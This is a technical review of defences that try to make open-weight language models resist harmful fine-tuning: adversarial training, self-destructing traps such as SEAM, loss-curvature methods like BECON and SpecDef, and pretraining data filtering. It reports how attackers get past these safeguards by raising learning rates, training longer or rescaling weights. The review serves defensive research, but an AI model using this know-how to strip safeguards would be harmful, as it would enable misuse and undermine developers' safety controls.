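L_safe = −log σ(log p(yₛ | x) − log p(yₕ | x)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the probabilities come from the model with the add-on. If the safe answer is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13. If the add-on puts the harmful answer ahead by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the model to correct this.

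To keep the model useful, Sanyal and colleagues remove the add-on before calculating a separate loss on general tasks, because the model would otherwise learn those tasks in a sabotaged state. This loss also penalises predictions that differ from those of the original model.

The adversary produces only low-rank changes, so resistance to full fine-tuning depends on how well the defence generalises beyond them. The defence is also a LoRA add-on, so a publisher would have to merge it into the weights before release. Otherwise, an attacker could leave it out.

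Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful score was 5.9% with AntiDote and 38.1% with standard supervised training, and accuracy on the useful tasks was slightly higher with AntiDote, at 92.8% instead of 90.9%. For Gemma 3 27B, the harmful score was 9.8% instead of 44.2%, and accuracy was again slightly higher, at 95.3% instead of 94.1%.

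In a second experiment, on four benchmarks including school maths, average accuracy was 66.4% with AntiDote and 66.2% without it. The harmful score was 6.3% with AntiDote and 15.2% without it. The caption of the results table calls this fine-tuning on benign benchmarks, but according to the text a fifth of the data was again harmful, so the experiment is not a clean test of benign fine-tuning. The tables also give accuracy only after training, so they don't show how much fine-tuning improved it.

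### RepNoise and Booster

Two earlier defences try to prevent harmful learning without simulating a long attack. RepNoise (Rosati et al.) makes the model's internal representations of harmful text look like random noise, which leaves little information for an attacker's fine-tuning to use. Booster (Huang et al.) simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to reduce that step's effect.

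In the comparison by Sanyal and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful score of 37.5% with RepNoise, hardly better than the 38.1% with standard training, and 8.8% with Booster. Both defences kept accuracy at about 92%.

Booster did far worse in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*. After full fine-tuning, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 57.4%, slightly higher than with ordinary safety training. With LoRA, the Booster model scored at most 8.0% on school maths, half as much as the model with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on everyday instructions, it scored 14.6% on MMLU, which is worse than random guessing, probably in part because its answers were badly formatted. The two papers used different models and attacks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Booster also simulates only one step of harmful fine-tuning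 during training, far fewer than the 2,000 steps of the real attack. Still, either paper alone would give a misleading impression of how reliable Booster is.

### Self-destructing models

The idea of a model that defeats harmful fine-tuning by design goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a published model to be no more useful to an attacker than one with random weights, so that the attacker might as well start from scratch. They define the attacker's advantage with n training examples as

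E_n(θ) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θ_random, Dₙ)).

Here M is performance on the harmful task, Dₙ is the attacker's dataset, and f is a way of fine-tuning. Each maximum covers all the methods and settings that the attacker has the resources to try. If the published model reaches 80% accuracy on the harmful task and a random one reaches 60%, the advantage is 20 points. An ideal defence reduces this advantage to zero or below.

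"Self-Destructing Models" introduces a training method that simulates fine-tuning on a harmful task and adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning works poorly. The method also trains the model on a task it should keep doing well. A "self-destructing" model in this sense is hard to fine-tune on the harmful task but otherwise still works. TAR later built on this scheme.

Henderson and colleagues tested the defense on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The defense was meant to stop the model from learning to identify a person's gender while still letting it learn to identify their profession. They replaced pronouns with neutral ones to make gender harder to identify. An attacker who could try 50 combinations of settings did no better with the defended model than with random weights. Simulating 16 attack steps came close to this result, although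 the actual attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

When the researchers then fine-tuned the defended model to identify professions, it did better than ordinary BERT-tiny. But the defence had already trained it on that task, which they acknowledge gave it an unfair advantage. They left it to future work to examine whether users could still fine-tune the model for other tasks.

### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

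*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that makes a model actually break down under harmful fine-tuning. SEAM relies on the overlap between gradients, which earlier appeared as an obstacle to selective protection. It trains the model so that the gradient on harmful data points in the opposite direction to the gradient on ordinary instructions. Gradient descent on harmful data then raises the loss on ordinary instructions.

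A small step of size η against h, the gradient of the harmful fine-tuning loss, changes the general loss by about −η(h·b), where b is the gradient of the general loss. If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.5, each harmful step with η = 0.1 raises the general loss by about 0.05.

SEAM's full loss has three terms:

L = L_unlearn + αL_refuse + β cos(h, b).

The first term makes harmful answers less probable, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the third pushes the gradients in opposite directions. Calculating the third term's gradient exactly would require second derivatives for billions of parameters, so SEAM estimates it by comparing gradients at nearby points.

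When only the third term was left out, attacks no longer reduced the model's general ability. Leaving out only the second made the model perform close to chance after the defence.

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B with 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps. In the table, harm is the average score from a classifier, and ability is average accuracy on four general benchmarks. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

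| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harm | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harm | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 4 times higher | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 10 times higher | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

After a gentle attack, the model was still fairly capable and harmless, but a strong attack destroyed it. Wang and colleagues report that the destroyed model was extremely hard to restore, although an attacker can always download a fresh copy and try a different approach.

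Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harm exceeds 10% while ability stays above 30%. No attack in their main series compromised a model defended with SEAM, but one did in a further test, in which they built the defence with half of the 14 categories of harm in their dataset and attacked with the rest. At the lowest learning rate, harm reached 11.7% with ability at 49.7%, still well below the undefended model's 27.1% harm. They also tried attacks that included a benign task in the loss, and report that SEAM held up. They leave to future work attacks that pursue one specific harmful task while preserving general ability, which is probably what a serious attacker would want.

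Their benign tests do include an undefended model. Before any fine-tuning, average ability was 50.8% with SEAM and 51.6% without it. The next table shows scores after fine-tuning on four harmless tasks.

| Task | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Classifying news articles | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School maths | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |

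This is better evidence of trainability than TAR's economics test. It is weakest for maths, because He and colleagues measured 18.4% on the same benchmark for Llama 2 before any training. Unless differences in the set-up explain the figures, neither model learned much maths, so the maths result is little evidence of trainability.

### SDD and CTRAP

Other methods make a model collapse under harmful fine-tuning without using opposing gradients. *SDD* (2025) trains a model to answer harmful requests with well-written but irrelevant text. For example, the model might respond to a request for a phishing email with a paragraph about gardening. Harmful fine-tuning then has to make these well-written answers less likely, and the paper reports that general ability falls markedly as a result.

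Yi and colleagues introduced CTRAP in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, it simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to respond by producing a fixed token. An attacker would end up with a model that repeats itself instead of complying. Because CTRAP simulates only one step, its success against a long attack depends on the model's collapse continuing to develop after that step.

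*SDD* concludes that the defence will not affect users with benign intentions, but whether any defence in the weights affects users depends on the data they fine-tune on rather than their intentions.

### Honest users near the forbidden domain

A defence that only blocks harmful learning limits how much a toxicologist can improve a model's abilities in toxicology. If the defence instead makes the model break down under such training, the toxicologist could lose the whole model, including abilities unrelated to poisons.

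An invented example shows when this could happen under SEAM. Let the harmful gradient be h = (1, 0) and the toxicologist's gradient be u = (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6 between them. If SEAM has set the cosine between h and the general gradient b to −0.5, then b is about (−0.5, 0.87) and u·b is about 0.39, so training on toxicology still improves general ability. If SEAM has set that cosine to −0.9, then b is about (−0.9, 0.44) and u·b is about −0.19, so training on the same data reduces general ability.

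In this two-dimensional picture, a user's gradient that lies between h and b begins to damage the model once its cosine with h exceeds √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between h and b. This threshold falls from 0.87 at c = −0.5 to 0.44 at c = −0.9, so a stronger trap catches more honest users. Real models have far more than two dimensions, and their gradients change during training, so these numbers do not measure how many users SEAM would catch.

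Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They fine-tuned Llama 2, with and without SEAM, on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, paired with answers from another language model. General ability rose rather than collapsing, from 50.8% to 52.4% with SEAM and from 51.6% to 52.6% without it. The SEAM model wrongly refused 8% of safe requests instead of 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones.

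That result is reassuring for someone building an assistant that is less quick to refuse. It is weaker evidence for a toxicologist, because a harmless answer to an alarming question may contain no specialist knowledge. The researchers also used only LoRA, which they class among the weaker attacks, too weak to make the model self-destruct. Full fine-tuning on the same prompts might have produced a different result.

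They also tested harmful data mixed into ordinary instructions, which resembles the retailer's situation. With 20% harmful examples, the SEAM model kept an ability score of 50.8%. Its harm reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% harm for the undefended model. This fairly large share of harmful data did not trigger the collapse at the learning rate they used, but harm was already close to their 10% limit, and they tested no mixtures with more than 20% harmful examples.

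SEAM's success with unfamiliar categories of harm is a further reason for caution. At the higher learning rates, fine-tuning on data from categories the defence had never covered still ruined the model, with ability falling as low as 26.6%. This helps against attackers, but it also means the destructive effect extends beyond the examples the developer chose, and nobody has measured how far.

A proper test would fully fine-tune a defended and an undefended model at ordinary learning rates on legitimate specialist material, such as a toxicology course or malware reports, then compare their specialist knowledge and general ability. Neither TAR's economics test nor any of SEAM's benign tests does this.

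A complete collapse would be obvious, unlike the loss of refusals after ordinary fine-tuning, which can go unnoticed. The user could download the model again and would lose only the training run. A partial collapse, such as the fall from about 51% to 43% that SEAM models showed at one of the milder attack settings, would be easier to miss. A toxicologist who tested the assistant only on toxicology might never connect its worse answers on other subjects with a defence in the original weights.

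## Slowing harmful training by reshaping the loss

A developer can also try to slow harmful fine-tuning rather than make it ruin the model. Several defences change the shape of the loss around the released weights so that gradient descent needs many more steps to produce a harmful model. This offers only weak resistance, and the model stays trainable for honest users only if the defence doesn't slow harmless training as well.

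### Curvature and the condition number

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and curvature describes how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move. With many parameters, the curvature forms a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ.

The singular values of the Hessian measure how strongly the loss curves along its main directions. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest:

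κ = σ_max / σ_min.

At κ = 1 the loss is shaped like a round bowl, and at high κ it is more like a long, narrow valley.

A toy loss with two parameters, L = 50x² + ½y², has curvature 100 along x and 1 along y, so its condition number κ is 100. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. If η exceeds 0.02, x grows with every step and training diverges. At η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step. The steep direction limits the learning rate, which makes progress along the shallow direction slow.

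A standard theorem covers losses that curve upwards in every direction. If the learning rate is 1/σ_max, the squared distance from the best parameters θ* after t steps is at most

‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖².

Reducing the right-hand side by a factor of 100 takes about 4.6κ steps, or about 460 at κ = 100 and 46,000 at κ = 10,000. If training were as slow as this bound allows, an attacker limited to 1,000 steps would succeed against the first model but fail against the second.

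### Why a slow bound doesn't prove slow training

The bound is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so real training may be much faster. Starting from x = 1, y = 0 in the example, one step at η = 0.01 reaches the minimum, although the bound allows 99% of the squared distance to remain. From x = 0, y = 10, the loss also starts at 50, but reducing it a hundredfold takes about 230 steps. The condition number and starting loss are the same in both cases, but training is faster from the first point because the slope there is ten times as steep.

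*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes the same objection and derives a lower bound on the loss that remains, which is what a defender needs. For κ above 2 and all but the smallest learning rates, the loss above its minimum L* satisfies

L(θₜ₊₁) − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ (L(θ₀) − L*) − c Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁻ⁱ⁾ ‖∇L(θᵢ)‖².

Here c is a positive number that grows with the learning rate, and the sum runs over the steps from 0 to t. (The paper starts the sum at step 1, but its derivation also requires the gradient at step 0.) A high κ keeps the first term large, and small gradients keep the subtracted term small.

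After one step from the steep starting point, the lower bound on the remaining loss is 48.5 − 99.0 = −50.5, which is uninformative because the loss can't be negative. After one step from the flatter point, the bound is 48.5 − 1.0 = 47.5, close to the true value of 49.0.

A defence of this kind therefore needs a plateau, a region around the released weights where the harmful loss has little slope. It also needs a steep direction to limit the learning rate. If the curvature in the example were 1 in both directions, an attacker could set η = 1 and reach the minimum in one step from anywhere.

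The theorem assumes a loss that curves upwards everywhere and plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. Language models' losses don't have that shape, and the attacks in the paper's experiments use AdamW, a common training method that scales the step separately for each parameter. The theory helps explain why a defence might work, but it can't guarantee how many steps an attacker will need.

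### Raising the condition number for one task only

Zheng and colleagues studied a much simpler case, in which they could calculate the Hessian exactly. Their model is a linear map θ that turns inputs into features. The attacker keeps θ fixed and trains a new final layer on those features, using squared error as the loss. The Hessian for that layer is

H = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX,

where X contains the inputs in the training data. The defender trains θ to raise κ for the harmful data and lower it for the useful data, while still performing well on the useful task.

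For example, suppose K is diag(4, 1) for the harmful data and diag(1, 4) for the useful data, so κ is 4 for both. If θ doubles the first feature, the first entry of each matrix quadruples. The harmful Hessian becomes diag(16, 1), with κ = 16, and the useful one becomes diag(4, 4), with κ = 1. The bound is now worse for harmful training and the best possible for useful training.

Zheng and colleagues claim that no θ can do this if the main directions of the two datasets line up perfectly, but it also depends on the amounts of variation along those directions. Suppose K is diag(4, 1) for the harmful data and diag(100, 1) for the useful data. The directions line up, but multiplying the second feature by ten gives diag(4, 100) and diag(100, 100). The harmful κ rises from 4 to 25 and the useful one falls from 100 to 1. No θ can do this when one matrix is a multiple of the other, because κ is then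 the same for both tasks.

In this linear setting, the Hessian H depends on the inputs but not on the desired answers, so a set of dangerous questions has the same Hessian whether it is paired with refusals or with full answers. The method can therefore separate tasks only if their inputs differ.

In an experiment on house prices, the "harmful" task was predicting sale prices and the useful one was predicting lot sizes, with data from different zones. The defence raised κ about 19-fold for the harmful task and cut it to about a twentieth for the useful one. Raising the harmful task's κ without protecting the useful task increased κ 90-fold for the harmful task and 72-fold for the useful one, so the protection was essential.

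The results for image classifiers were less clear. The harmful task was recognising car models, and the useful task was general image recognition. In a vision transformer, the harmful κ rose about eightfold, and accuracy on the useful task rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. In ResNet18, an older type of network, the harmful κ rose only 2.4-fold, and accuracy on the useful task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. By the theorem's bound, an attacker would need about 2.4 times as many steps, which is a small obstacle. The attacker in these tests trained only the final layer, so they provide little evidence about full fine-tuning.

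*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* adapted this method to Llama 2 7B and found no benefit. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, harmful scores ranged from 28% to 39% across three tasks, compared with 24% to 36% for ordinary safety training. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, so its inventors might have adapted it more effectively.

### How BECON combines steepness and flatness

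BECON, the method that *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proposes, adds three terms to ordinary safety training:

L = L_align + λ₁L_plateau + λ₂ minₖ‖gₖ‖² − λ₃ maxₖ‖gₖ‖².

L_align is the usual loss on harmful requests with safe answers. BECON calculates L_plateau by taking a trial step of length ρ that lowers the harmful loss and measuring how far that loss falls. For a small step, the fall is about ρ‖∇L_harm‖, so penalising the fall flattens the harmful loss around the current weights. BECON gives more weight to examples whose loss changes most. Booster has a very similar term.

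The last two terms are meant to raise κ on harmful data. Calculating the singular values of a Hessian for billions of parameters is impractical, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and calculates each group's gradient gₖ. It then makes the shortest of these gradients shorter and the longest longer. In an approximate Hessian built from the same gradients, this lowers the smallest non-zero singular value and raises the largest.

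The paper's usual batch size gives only four groups, which provide very little information about a Hessian with so many directions. The researchers measured the actual condition number in only one small component of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, where it did rise. The terms also partly conflict, because L_plateau shrinks harmful gradients while the last term lengthens the longest one.

### Resistance, stability and trainability on Llama 2

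The paper tests BECON for resistance, stability and trainability on Llama 2 7B. To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned defended models with LoRA on harmful data alone. The table gives the harmful score after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Defence | 5 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
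| Booster | 1.4% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

BECON almost completely prevented harm from a short attack but had lost most of its effect after 50 passes. By 100 passes, all four defences were within four points of each other. These figures come from a single random seed, and the other two seeds gave far worse scores for RepNoise after 20 passes.

The attacker's learning rate mattered just as much. After five passes, BECON's harmful score rose from 1.0% to 34.3% when the rate was five times as high, and to 47.9% when it was ten times as high. Rosati and colleagues' 2026 paper on SpecDef had warned that flattening the loss alone is unlikely to work because it lets the attacker use a higher learning rate. BECON's steep directions are supposed to prevent this, but in these tests they didn't do so for long.

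The comparison doesn't include a model with only ordinary safety training, so it can't show how many steps BECON adds. In a separate test, full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised BECON's score to only 5.9%. Qi and colleagues raised an unprotected Llama 2's score to 80.0% with the same number of examples, although they used different data, settings and judge. The difference suggests that BECON has an effect against small attacks.

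The paper suggests that scores are similar after the strongest attacks because current defences share a limit. A simpler explanation is that these attacks remove all the safeguards, and a fully attacked Llama 2 scores about 55% with this judge.

The next table shows stability and trainability. The first four tests use the model as released, and the last three use it after harmless fine-tuning on the task itself.

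| Test | Base model | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.66% | 45.14% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 38.94% | 42.54% |
| ARC (science questions) | 76.30% | 71.74% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 58.96% | 55.26% |
| SST2 (sentiment), after fine-tuning | 93.90% | 93.50% |
| AG News (news topics), after fine-tuning | 84.10% | 88.47% |
| GSM8K (school maths), after fine-tuning | 18.17% | 15.97% |

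BECON lowered the model's scores on ARC and HellaSwag by about four points before any further training. The model remained trainable on the two classification tasks but became less trainable on maths.

BECON scored lower in maths than the base model but higher than a Llama 2 model with ordinary safety training, which reached only 12.2% after fine-tuning on clean maths data in another experiment. The second comparison matters more to a publisher who would have trained the model to refuse anyway. The paper doesn't give maths scores before fine-tuning, so neither comparison shows how much the models learned.

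None of the three harmless tasks resembles the harmful data, so these tests can't show how much BECON would slow a toxicologist's training.

### Mixed benign and harmful data

BECON works better when only part of the training data is harmful, as in the retailer's chat logs. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, mostly maths problems, and varied the share that were harmful. The table gives averages over three seeds.

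| Safety method | Harmful score, no harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Maths accuracy, 25% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.1% | 27.9% | 10.5% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 13.5% | 15.7% |
| BECON | 1.9% | 7.1% | 15.6% |

When the training data was clean, there was almost no harmful behaviour for BECON to prevent. When a quarter of the data was harmful, BECON cut the harmful score to a quarter of that for ordinary safety training and gave higher maths accuracy. When a fifth was harmful, it had the lowest harmful score of five methods in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

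BECON also kept harmful scores between 2.5% and 3.0% when 10% of the training data came from a harmful dataset that the researchers hadn't used to build the defence, compared with 11.3% to 15.8% for ordinary safety training. This is good evidence that BECON would protect a retailer who trains with moderate settings, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker, who can remove the harmless examples and raise the learning rate.

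The same kind of experiment can test the theory that a defence needs both a plateau and a high condition number. The next table shows harmful scores for Llama 2 when a fifth of the data was harmful.

| Terms added to safety training | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 34.6% | 23.9% |
| Condition number only | 12.5% | 13.6% | 20.1% |
| Plateau only | 13.1% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
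| Both | 11.2% | 13.6% | 3.7% |

The evidence that both the plateau term and the condition-number terms are necessary is mixed. Combining them mattered for maths, the example discussed in the paper's main text. (The main text gives 10.4% for the plateau term alone, while the appendix gives the 8.9% shown here.) On the two classification tasks, either part alone achieved nearly all the improvement, and on AG News, adding the plateau term to the condition-number terms made no difference.

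Applying BECON to Llama 2 took 5.7 hours of computing, about twice as long as TAR or RepNoise, but needed less memory. A publisher applies the defence only once, so the extra time is unlikely to decide which defence to use.

### SpecDef: the same outputs, but unstable training

SpecDef, the defence by Rosati and colleagues that keeps a model usable but makes it untrainable, raises the curvature of the loss for all training data. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a huge factor α and compensates elsewhere in the model, so the outputs hardly change.

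Models that give the same output can respond very differently to training. For example, a toy model multiplies its input first by a and then by b. For an input of 1, the output is 1 if a = b = 1, and also if a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. Both versions are then trained towards an output of 1.1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss. The gradient with respect to b is a(ab − 1.1), which is −0.1 in the first version and −100 in the second. After one step, the first version's output is about 1.002 and the second's is about 1,001.

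A lower learning rate would keep the second version stable, but it would have to be about two in a million or less. In practice, a rate can also be so low that the updates are too small to have any effect. SpecDef raises α until the highest stable learning rate is below the lowest rate at which the model still learns.

The paper supports this with theorems in which the number of training steps grows with the largest curvature. Like the bound based on κ, these theorems only give a number of steps that is enough for training to succeed. Training may succeed sooner, so the experiments are better evidence.

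Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama 3.1 model from which another method had removed dangerous biology knowledge. With α = 10,000, every attempt to retrain that knowledge diverged at all five learning rates, within about 13 steps on average. They counted a run as diverged once perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, had doubled. WMDP accuracy stayed around 20%.

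Protecting refusals took a larger factor. α had to reach 1 million before every harmful fine-tuning run diverged at every learning rate. On OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, α = 10,000 was enough against LoRA. Training methods that account for curvature didn't get around SpecDef at high values of α either. But if α is too small, the defence can speed training up.

SpecDef also makes models larger, which its stable benchmark scores don't reflect. Applying it to every layer of a model with 360 million parameters increased the total to 876 million, and every user would have to run the larger model. Treating only a few layers adds fewer parameters.

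Harmless training diverges in the same way, so a working SpecDef would have blocked most of the open-weight research that Miller and colleagues reviewed.

Rosati and colleagues see SpecDef mainly as a way to prevent accidents, such as the unintended loss of refusals. It would keep the retailer from damaging the safeguards, but only by preventing the retailer from training the model at all. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions could use the ideas of Zheng and colleagues to slow training only on particular data. How well such versions worked would again depend on how much harmful and useful data overlap.

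### Earlier defences at different learning rates

Besides TAR, Rosati and colleagues attacked nine earlier defences at several learning rates, using models that other researchers had published. The next table gives the average number of training steps before Llama 3 models with some of these defences scored above 60% on the biology part of WMDP.

| Defence | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
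|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breakers | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | not within 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with flattening | not within 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | not within 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |

ELM, NPO and GradDiff are methods for removing knowledge, and circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal representation of harmful content. Several of these defences look strong at the lowest learning rate, but none delayed the attack beyond 63 steps on average at the highest.

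GradDiff averaged 223 steps, but its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 248. Flattening the loss around an NPO model may have helped a little, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

The defence that lasted longest at the highest rate was filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The filtered model took 126 steps to pass 60% at that rate, and hadn't passed it after 510 steps at a third of the rate. This model is a different base model from the others, so the step counts aren't directly comparable.

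### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on how much security SpecDef and similar methods can provide. An attacker who understands the defence can make training fast again, using resources that grow in proportion to the size of the model. If the largest singular value among the defended weight matrices is M, the attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by working with a model at most about k times as large.

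Raising M brings the defender diminishing returns. With M = 1 million, a model three times as large reduces the value to 100. With M = 1 billion, a model four and a half times as large gives the same result. Making the defence a thousand times stronger therefore forces the attacker to use a model only 50% larger.

The researchers tested this on the 360-million-parameter model. The attack against α = 10 million increased the memory needed from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Many gaming computers have that much graphics memory. For a very large model the same proportional increase could be expensive, so the defence might still deter attackers with little money or expertise. Rosati and colleagues don't expect it to stop a state that wants to develop weapons.

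The theorem covers defences that leave a model's outputs almost unchanged and slow training by raising the largest curvature of the loss without limit. A companion theorem shows that such defences must work by changing the singular values of the weight matrices. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between those matrices can't amplify signals or their derivatives much. The basic proofs apply to simple feed-forward networks, and the paper extends the result to common architectures under further technical assumptions.

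Rosati and colleagues go further and conclude that any defence designed to maximise the training time for harmful goals is open to the same attack. The theorems alone don't establish this, because TAR and BECON change what a model does and how it responds to harmful data, so they aren't purely changes to the weights that leave its outputs the same. The better evidence that these two defences are weak is that ordinary training defeats them when it runs longer or at a higher learning rate.

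The wider conclusion also depends on ruling out two other ways of slowing training. One is to trap gradient descent at a point where the loss is high but every small step raises it. The paper cites research showing that such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find. The other is to start the attacker far from the weights a harmful model needs. The paper argues this distance is always small, because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks.

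That argument is reasonable for refusals, since the model already has the knowledge it refuses to share. It is weaker for knowledge that was never in the pretraining data. The filtered model's results in the paper's comparison suggest that a greater distance can slow an attacker considerably.

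## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses still has whatever it learned about them in pretraining, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training. If the developer leaves material about these viruses out of the pretraining data, the model learns much less about them. The attacker then has to obtain data on the missing knowledge and train the model on it, which takes much more training than undoing refusals. How well the safeguard works depends largely on how hard the data are to get.

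### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one with all the data and the others without most of the text related to biological threats.

The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

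In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Much of this text was probably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter finds 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on the biology part of WMDP. That score is weak evidence of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions of the test. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other doesn't show the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer.

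The filtered models did no better than guessing on the version without answer options. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but above models defended with circuit breakers. The researchers found no overall loss on MMLU's non-biology subjects or on three tests of common sense and reading.

### Harmful and harmless fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. They made two runs with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models that had circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with circuit breakers did.

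As noted earlier, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable data could restore the filtered model's missing performance for less than $100 of computing. Casper therefore went too far in saying, in a University of Oxford announcement (2025), that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

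The later sweep by Rosati and colleagues restored a filtered model's WMDP accuracy in far fewer steps at its highest learning rate, but this result is hard to compare with that of O'Brien and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate and scored their models on the harder versions of WMDP, while Rosati and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach 60% on the biology part. The amount of training in a step also varies, because a step can cover more or less text.

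O'Brien and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with harmless text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change, but the circuit breakers quickly stopped working. Circuit breakers disrupt the use of knowledge that is still in the model, and almost any further training can undo the disruption. General encyclopedia articles can't supply the knowledge that a filtered model never learned. A retailer could therefore fine-tune a filtered model on customer chats without accidentally teaching it the missing biology.

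### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well.

Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this and made it more resistant to prompts containing worked examples. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The danger may be limited when the information is easy to find, because someone who can search for a paper can also read it without the model. A model that could combine many papers into a working plan would be more worrying, and these questions didn't test for that.

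Filtering is also better at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than at preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text, and found that these models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. They suspect that a model can produce toxic text without precise facts, whereas an answer about virology depends on details from a few documents. If so, filtering would do little to prevent the fraudster's phishing emails.

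The researchers also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added these versions to the last phase of pretraining. This slowed later attacks slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

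### Undoing a filter on viral proteins

The sequences of viral proteins are mostly public, so an attacker who wants to restore them to a protein language model needs little more than computing power. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes left out of its training data, and the model improved at some dual-use tasks. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the experiment couldn't show how much of the missing ability fine-tuning had restored.

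In an October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared protein models trained with and without viral proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. The models have the same architecture as ESM-2, a widely used open model. The widest filter removed 4.8% of the sequences.

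The filter mainly weakened predictions for viral proteins, especially in the larger models. The researchers measured how well each model's predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, this correlation rose by 0.196 for viral proteins and 0.232 for others. In models trained without viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071 for viral proteins but by 0.231 for others. Filtering eliminated nearly two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins and almost none of the improvement on others.

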